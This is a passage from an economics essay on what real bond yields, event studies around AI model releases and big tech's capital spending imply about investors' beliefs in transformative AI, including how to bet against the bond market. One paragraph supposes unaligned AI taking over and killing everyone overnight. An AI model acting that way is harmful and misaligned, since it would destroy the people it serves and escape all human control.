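For all releases together, the evidence is only suggestive. Only one of the four results passes the usual 5% threshold, and correcting for choosing the better of two windows doubles its p-value from 0.039 to 0.078.

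The evidence is stronger for the "faster" releases. The authors sorted the dates using a Metaculus question about when general AI will arrive. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 "faster" releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17. One group may have passed the threshold and the other missed it by chance, but the authors also ranked the releases by how far the forecast moved. In the short window, yields fell more when the forecast moved earlier by more (corrected p = 0.003), but this pattern disappeared in the long window (p = 0.441).

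No single release produced the result. This was worth checking because GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Without certain sets of two or three dates, yields still fell around "faster" releases, but the falls were no longer significant. An earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi, which covered only releases in 2023 and 2024, also found falling yields, so the result held when another year of data was added.

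Nvidia's share price moved around these releases much as it did around random dates. This is odd, because shares in the leading maker of AI chips should have reacted if investors were learning something important about AI. The shares swing so much that a reaction might be hard to see, but it is still strange that the clearest response came from government bonds.

### Why might good AI news lower yields?

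In the simplest model, yields fall if people expect less growth or become less worried about extinction, and neither is an obvious reaction to a better chatbot. The size of the required changes is also hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, to explain the fall in yields, the average release would have had to lower expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or the yearly chance of extinction or a post-scarcity economy by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 points off annual growth or 2.9 points off the yearly chance.

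They can also rule out the explanation that only investors' view of extinction risk changed. An ordinary Treasury bond and an inflation-linked one are both worthless after extinction, so a change in that risk alone should move their prices by the same proportion. But the ratio between the two prices changed at maturities of nine years or more, so investors must also have changed their minds about something else, possibly long-run inflation.

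In other explanations, growth expectations can rise while yields fall. In Maresca's model of unequal gains, the people whose trading sets the price of safe bonds miss out on the boom. In Ricardo Caballero's account of a savings glut, bond buyers can be doing very well. Rich households' extra saving lowers interest rates, and the low rates help keep share prices and AI investment high.

Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest that government yields fell because faster growth would make the US government's debt easier to repay, so lenders would accept a lower yield. Some evidence against this is that the cost of insuring against a US government default hardly changed around the releases. Corporate bond yields also fell around "faster" releases, and the gap between corporate and government yields didn't widen, as it might have if only the government had become safer. But AI may also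 have made some companies safer, which could have kept the gap from widening.

Daniel Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of closed-weight models, which companies keep on their own servers, but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download. All the flagship models in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample are closed. Open models may spread the gains from AI more widely, while closed ones leave more of the gains with a few companies' shareholders. If so, Björkegren's result would fit the explanations based on inequality and saving better than the one based on government debt. This is a guess, and open models might also make investors more worried about misuse.

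None of these mechanisms explains why yields did not rise around the 13 "slower" releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases weren't really bad news. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI would match human intelligence before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 0.5 points around them, compared with 1.3 points around the "faster" ones.

These findings fit poorly with Halperin's argument, which needs yields to rise as investors take AI more seriously. If good AI news lowers yields instead, investors could be growing more convinced even when bond yields make them appear indifferent. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors do take transformative AI seriously, which seems to be the opposite of what Halperin infers from the same market.

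The two conclusions are compatible, though, because Andrews and Farboodi count any AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards as transformative. Investors could expect that kind of AI, with most of the gains going to shareholders, while considering 30% growth or extinction very unlikely. Halperin's claim about the extreme scenarios can therefore still hold, but low yields are weak evidence about whether investors expect a moderate boom.

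It is also unclear how long the falls last. Thirty permanent falls of 0.1 percentage points would have lowered yields by three points, but yields rose overall during the period. Either something else raised yields by even more, or the falls wore off after the six weeks that Andrews and Farboodi measured.

### What technology companies' spending implies

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses corporate investment, rather than bond yields, to work out what the managers of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle must believe about AI to justify their spending. The five companies invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts put the total at about $755 billion for 2026, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027.

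They assume that managers expect to at least break even. In their model, a company's ideal stock of equipment grows in line with its productivity, so the size of a surge in investment shows how much managers think productivity has risen. Spending from 2024 to 2027 implies that AI-sector productivity has risen by a factor of about 2.7.

The authors then assume that 2029 and 2030 each have a 50% chance of another jump of the same size. They chose these odds to represent maximum uncertainty. AI adds 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030 if there are no further jumps, and 58 if there are two. Growth after 2030 is also uncertain, which is why their long-run forecast of about 7% a year barely changes safe interest rates.

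Managers may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter compare the spending with the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s, when companies built far more than customers wanted. They add that in a race where the winner takes most of the market, every company may invest as if it will win. The long-run growth figure is even less reliable, because it comes from share prices rather than investment. Wachter and Wachter add an assumed 5-point premium for the risk of shares to the 30-year real yield of 2.7%, then subtract the 1.06% dividend yield, which gives growth of about 7%. A 3-point premium would give less than 5%.

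## Real yields since 2022 and the case that investors are wrong

Long-term real rates have risen considerably since January 2023, when Chow and colleagues called them low. The US 30-year real yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022 and, according to Halperin, 2.75% on 31 March 2026. By 24 September it was about 2.95%, according to *The Scott Bessent Trade* (Kotok 2026), an investor's newsletter. In August the Treasury sold 30-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.973%. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) reports that this was the highest yield at such an auction since October 2001, though the Treasury sold no 30-year inflation-linked bonds for more than eight of those years.

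The 30-year real yield has probably passed 3% since then. Dow Jones' *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026) reports an ordinary 30-year Treasury yield of 5.295% on 23 November. The figures in EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) imply a gap of about 2.2 points between ordinary and real ten-year yields in early December. A similar gap at thirty years would put the real yield at roughly 3.1%.

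The Federal Reserve's monthly averages, from FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, give the path up to May 2026:

| Month | Average 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| November 2021 (the low) | −0.44% |
| November 2022 | 1.60% |
| October 2023 | 2.48% |
| September 2024 | 1.93% |
| September 2025 | 2.49% |
| May 2026 | 2.73% |

The timing of the rise doesn't fit an AI explanation very well. About 60% of the climb from the 2021 low to September 2026 came before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The yield was almost the same in September 2025 as in October 2023, although most of the important AI models came out between those dates. October 2023 was a temporary peak, so that comparison is a little unfair, but measured from December 2023 the rise is still only about half a percentage point.

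### Why yields rose

Chow and colleagues attributed the 2022 rise in real yields to high inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. Halperin gave the Mercatus Center much the same explanation for the whole rise since the pandemic. Tipswatch attributes the 2026 increase mostly to another inflation shock.

Higher expected inflation shouldn't by itself raise the yields on inflation-linked bonds much. The central bank's response can raise them more, because investors who expect high short-term real rates want a higher yield on long bonds too. But keeping short-term real rates two percentage points higher for three years would add only about 0.2 points to the average over thirty years. A rise of more than a point would require investors to expect high rates for much longer, or to want more compensation for the risk of holding long bonds.

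Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, tried to separate the causes. They studied the natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had faded. They estimated it from bond prices as the rate investors expect five to ten years ahead, using four models designed to remove the compensation for risk. On average, the estimates rose 1.16 percentage points from their lows in 2020 and 2021 to September 2025.

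They then added up the changes in the natural rate within a day either side of three kinds of news. The rate rose by 0.23 points around 52 events that affected the government's finances, such as budget estimates and election results. It fell by 0.28 points around 26 AI model releases and by 0.23 points around Federal Reserve meetings. So the rate rose by roughly 1.4 points on other days, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle.

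The AI result uses mostly the same dates as Andrews and Farboodi, who found that yields fall around model releases, so it doesn't independently confirm their finding. Three-day windows also miss anything investors learn gradually, from company earnings or from using the models at work. The data end before the 2026 climb.

Government debt may matter more for actual bond yields than for the natural rate. A government that borrows more needs investors to hold more long-term bonds, and they may want extra compensation for the risk. Christensen and Rudebusch's models remove that compensation. Christensen and Rudebusch cite an earlier study that found ten-year inflation-linked yields rose by about half a percentage point around fiscal news between February 2020 and October 2023, which would be a substantial part of the increase.

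Companies are also competing with governments for savings. In August 2026, Robertson reported in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that governments and AI companies were selling more bonds, and that real borrowing costs in the major economies were at their highest in over ten years. Halperin's example is a Meta bond of about $27 billion, which he understood to be the largest ever from a company with a good credit rating. If this borrowing explains the rise, AI is already raising real rates, but only because companies want to build data centres. This doesn't require lenders to expect 30% growth or have any view about extinction.

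Investors might also expect AI to bring a moderate boom. Under the Ramsey rule with σ at 1, real yields could have risen by 1.35 points between the end of 2022 and September 2026 because investors came to expect growth of 3.35% a year instead of 2%. Growth at that rate is close to the late-1990s scenario that Halperin finds plausible.

Events in November 2026 are slight evidence against the explanations that involve AI. A Chinese market report, 金融界's *AI抛售风暴之下，市场交易逻辑从抗通胀转向防经济放缓* (2026), describes a sell-off in AI shares that month and fears that cloud companies would delay their investments. If hopes for AI or borrowing to build it were the main reason real yields were high, yields should have fallen. Instead the ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% to 2.92% between 6 and 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026).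 The Chinese report also says that central banks in the US and UK had become more willing to tighten policy, which is a more natural explanation for the rise.

Most of the rise in real yields since 2022 therefore probably has little to do with transformative AI, though nobody has a good explanation for all of it.

### If AI caused the whole rise

A probability p of extinction or explosive growth within T years adds roughly −ln(1−p)/T to a T-year yield. Solving for p gives the probability that would explain a given rise in the yield. The figures below are only illustrative, because they assume that investors gave transformative AI no chance in December 2022 and that nothing else has moved real yields since.

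| Bond and date | Real yield | Rise since end of 2022 | Implied chance of extinction or explosive growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-year, 31 March 2026 | 2.75% | 1.15 points | 29% within thirty years |
| 30-year, 24 September 2026 | 2.95% | 1.35 points | 33% within thirty years |
| 30-year, late November 2026 (estimated) | 3.1% | 1.5 points | 36% within thirty years |
| 10-year, 2 December 2026 | 2.91% | 1.31 points | 12% within ten years |

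If the boom could start at any time in the decade, the ten-year figure would be closer to 20%, because a late start would leave people less rich when the decade ended.

These numbers depend heavily on the starting point. In January 2023, Chow and colleagues' model put the real rate without any prospect of transformative AI at 2.8%, well above the actual yield at the time. By September 2026, the actual yield was 0.15 percentage points above that rate. Starting from 2.8% instead of 1.6% lowers the implied chance of transformative AI within thirty years from 33% to about 4%. The chance could also be higher than 33% if ageing populations or something else has been pulling yields down.

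This weakens the authors' 2023 claim about the next 30 to 50 years. In their model, a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 adds 1.1 percentage points to the 30-year rate, and yields have since risen by more than that. The rise is large enough that investors could have gone from no belief in transformative AI to taking it quite seriously.

The claim about short horizons still holds. A 50% chance of extinction within ten years would add 6.9 points to the ten-year yield, about five times the actual rise. Even if AI had caused the entire rise, investors would be far from holding the beliefs Halperin argues against.

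### How to bet against the bond market

The other conclusion Chow and colleagues offered in 2023 was that investors are wrong. Anyone who thinks so can bet on rising real rates by shorting long-term government bonds, which means borrowing them, selling them, and hoping to buy them back later at a lower price.

A bond that pays $100, adjusted for inflation, in thirty years and nothing before then sells for about $62 at a real yield of 1.6%. If yields immediately rise by three percentage points, roughly what Cotra's timelines imply, its price drops to about $26. Someone who sold it short at $62 can then buy it back at $26 and keep $36, before costs.

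Traders make quick estimates using a bond's duration, the percentage its price falls when yields rise by one point. Chow and colleagues mention a fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds with a duration of 20 years, which by this rule would lose 60% if yields rose three points. The true loss would be closer to 45%, because each further rise in yields takes a percentage of a price that has already fallen.

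They used the same method to estimate how much money was at stake:

- Private investors held about $17 trillion of US government bonds, with an average duration of about four years.
- A three-point rise would therefore cut their value by 12%, or $2.04 trillion.
- Bonds with more than ten years to run accounted for 55% of that sensitivity. Counting only those gives $1.1 trillion, which the authors rounded down to $1 trillion.

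This is how much the market would be overpricing the bonds if Cotra were right. No trader could collect all of it, because selling on that scale would push prices down long before the trader had finished.

The bet has made money so far. By September 2026 the thirty-year bond in the example would have had just over 26 years left. At a yield of 2.95% it would have been worth about $47 before the inflation adjustment, a quarter less than at the end of 2022. The short seller also owes that adjustment, but she earns interest on the cash from the sale. She would have made money even if AI had nothing to do with the rise in yields, so her profit is not evidence that she was right about AI.

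Betting against the long-bond fund could also have lost money, depending on when the trader started. Between October 2023 and September 2024 the 30-year real yield fell by 0.55 points, and the bet would have lost about 11%. A trader who had borrowed heavily to make it might have had to give up before yields recovered.

Borrowing cheaply and spending the money now avoids this problem, because the borrower gains by having the money before the world ends or becomes very rich, even if no one else changes their mind. Chow and colleagues suggest that philanthropists could borrow to fund AI safety work. But the borrower has to repay the loan if neither happens, and most people can't borrow at the rate the US government pays. Borrowing has also become more expensive since 2022.

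### Can informed investors correct the price?

Prices reflect what the best-informed investors believe only if those investors have a reason to trade, and one critic argues that they don't. He imagines a machine that pays out $100 the day after transformative AI arrives. By then its owner will be either dead or so rich that $100 hardly matters, so nobody would pay for the machine the day before, or the day before that, and its price is zero from the start. He concludes that someone who expects transformative AI soon will just spend more, and that a few people spending more can't move global interest rates. He thinks it would take tens of millions of savers.

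This works for the machine but not for a short sale, which pays whenever yields rise. Suppose an investor expects transformative AI in ten years and thinks other people will be convinced in five. Once convinced, they will want their money sooner, so they will save less or want a higher yield to hold bonds, and yields will rise. She can then close her position and has five years to enjoy the profit. She doesn't need a greater fool, because the people who push yields up do so for their own reasons.

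The critic's claim about tens of millions of savers also seems too strong. A small number of people and institutions own a large share of the world's wealth, and they can push bond yields up by selling bonds to buy other assets, without spending more than before.

But he is right that this is a bet on when other people will change their minds. If they do so only a month before the technology arrives, the investor has little time to spend her winnings, and if they never do, she gets nothing. An informed investor who expects others to change their minds late or suddenly would not make the bet, so the price would not reflect what she knows.

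Chow and colleagues anticipated the extreme version of this, in which unaligned AI kills everybody overnight. They answer that anyone who refuses to bet for this reason must believe both that the takeover will be very fast and that markets will fail to see it coming. That is a fair answer for somebody who expects years of visible progress first. It is less convincing over short horizons, because everyone else has less time to catch on, and Halperin considers his argument strongest over short horizons.

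Commenters on the post raised more practical doubts. One thought that traders had never put a probability on transformative AI, in which case prices contain no information about it. Another replied that this makes no difference, because traders who ignore an important probability leave a profit for somebody else to make. That reply assumes somebody can make the trade. A third commenter pointed out that the trading firm Jane Street, where plenty of people read about AI risk, doesn't make years-long bets on interest rates. An employee who wanted to would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars. Investors who expect transformative AI soon may also prefer AI shares, which would leave the bond market to people who don't expect it.

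The same commenters argued about how quickly investors reacted to Covid-19. Some readers of the forum were worried by late January 2020, but American share prices only started to crash around 20 February. One defender of the market noted that 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries outside China each reported ten or more new cases. Another noted that the crash came about three weeks before most of the public caught on. On either view, investors were at most a few weeks behind the most alert observers. A delay like that hardly matters if AI takes decades to transform the economy, but it could matter a great deal if the change takes months.

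### Do forecasters have a better record?

Anyone who rejects the market's view needs another guide, and most AI forecasters have recently been too cautious. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on ordinary questions, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts came closer but still expected too little progress, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

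This is a reason to distrust cautious outsiders, and bond investors may well be among them. But Todd's results can't show that bond investors were wrong, because he scored predictions about things like test results and company revenue, and bond prices contain no prediction about FrontierMath scores.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, now gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That forecast is compatible with a ten-year real yield of 2.91%. Suppose investors accept a 50% chance, the middle of that range, and think such AI would have a one-in-four chance of leading to extinction or 30% growth by the end of 2036. They would then see a 12.5% chance of either outcome within ten years, which would add about 1.3 points to the ten-year yield, close to the actual rise of 1.31 points since 2022.

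A quarter may be too low, but it isn't absurd, since construction and regulation could hold growth well below 30% even with such AI. An investor who thought three-quarters of those outcomes would end in extinction or explosive growth would want about 4.7 percentage points more yield on a ten-year bond, and market yields are clearly too low to fit that view. So forecasters and bond investors could agree about when such AI will arrive but disagree about what it would do to the economy.
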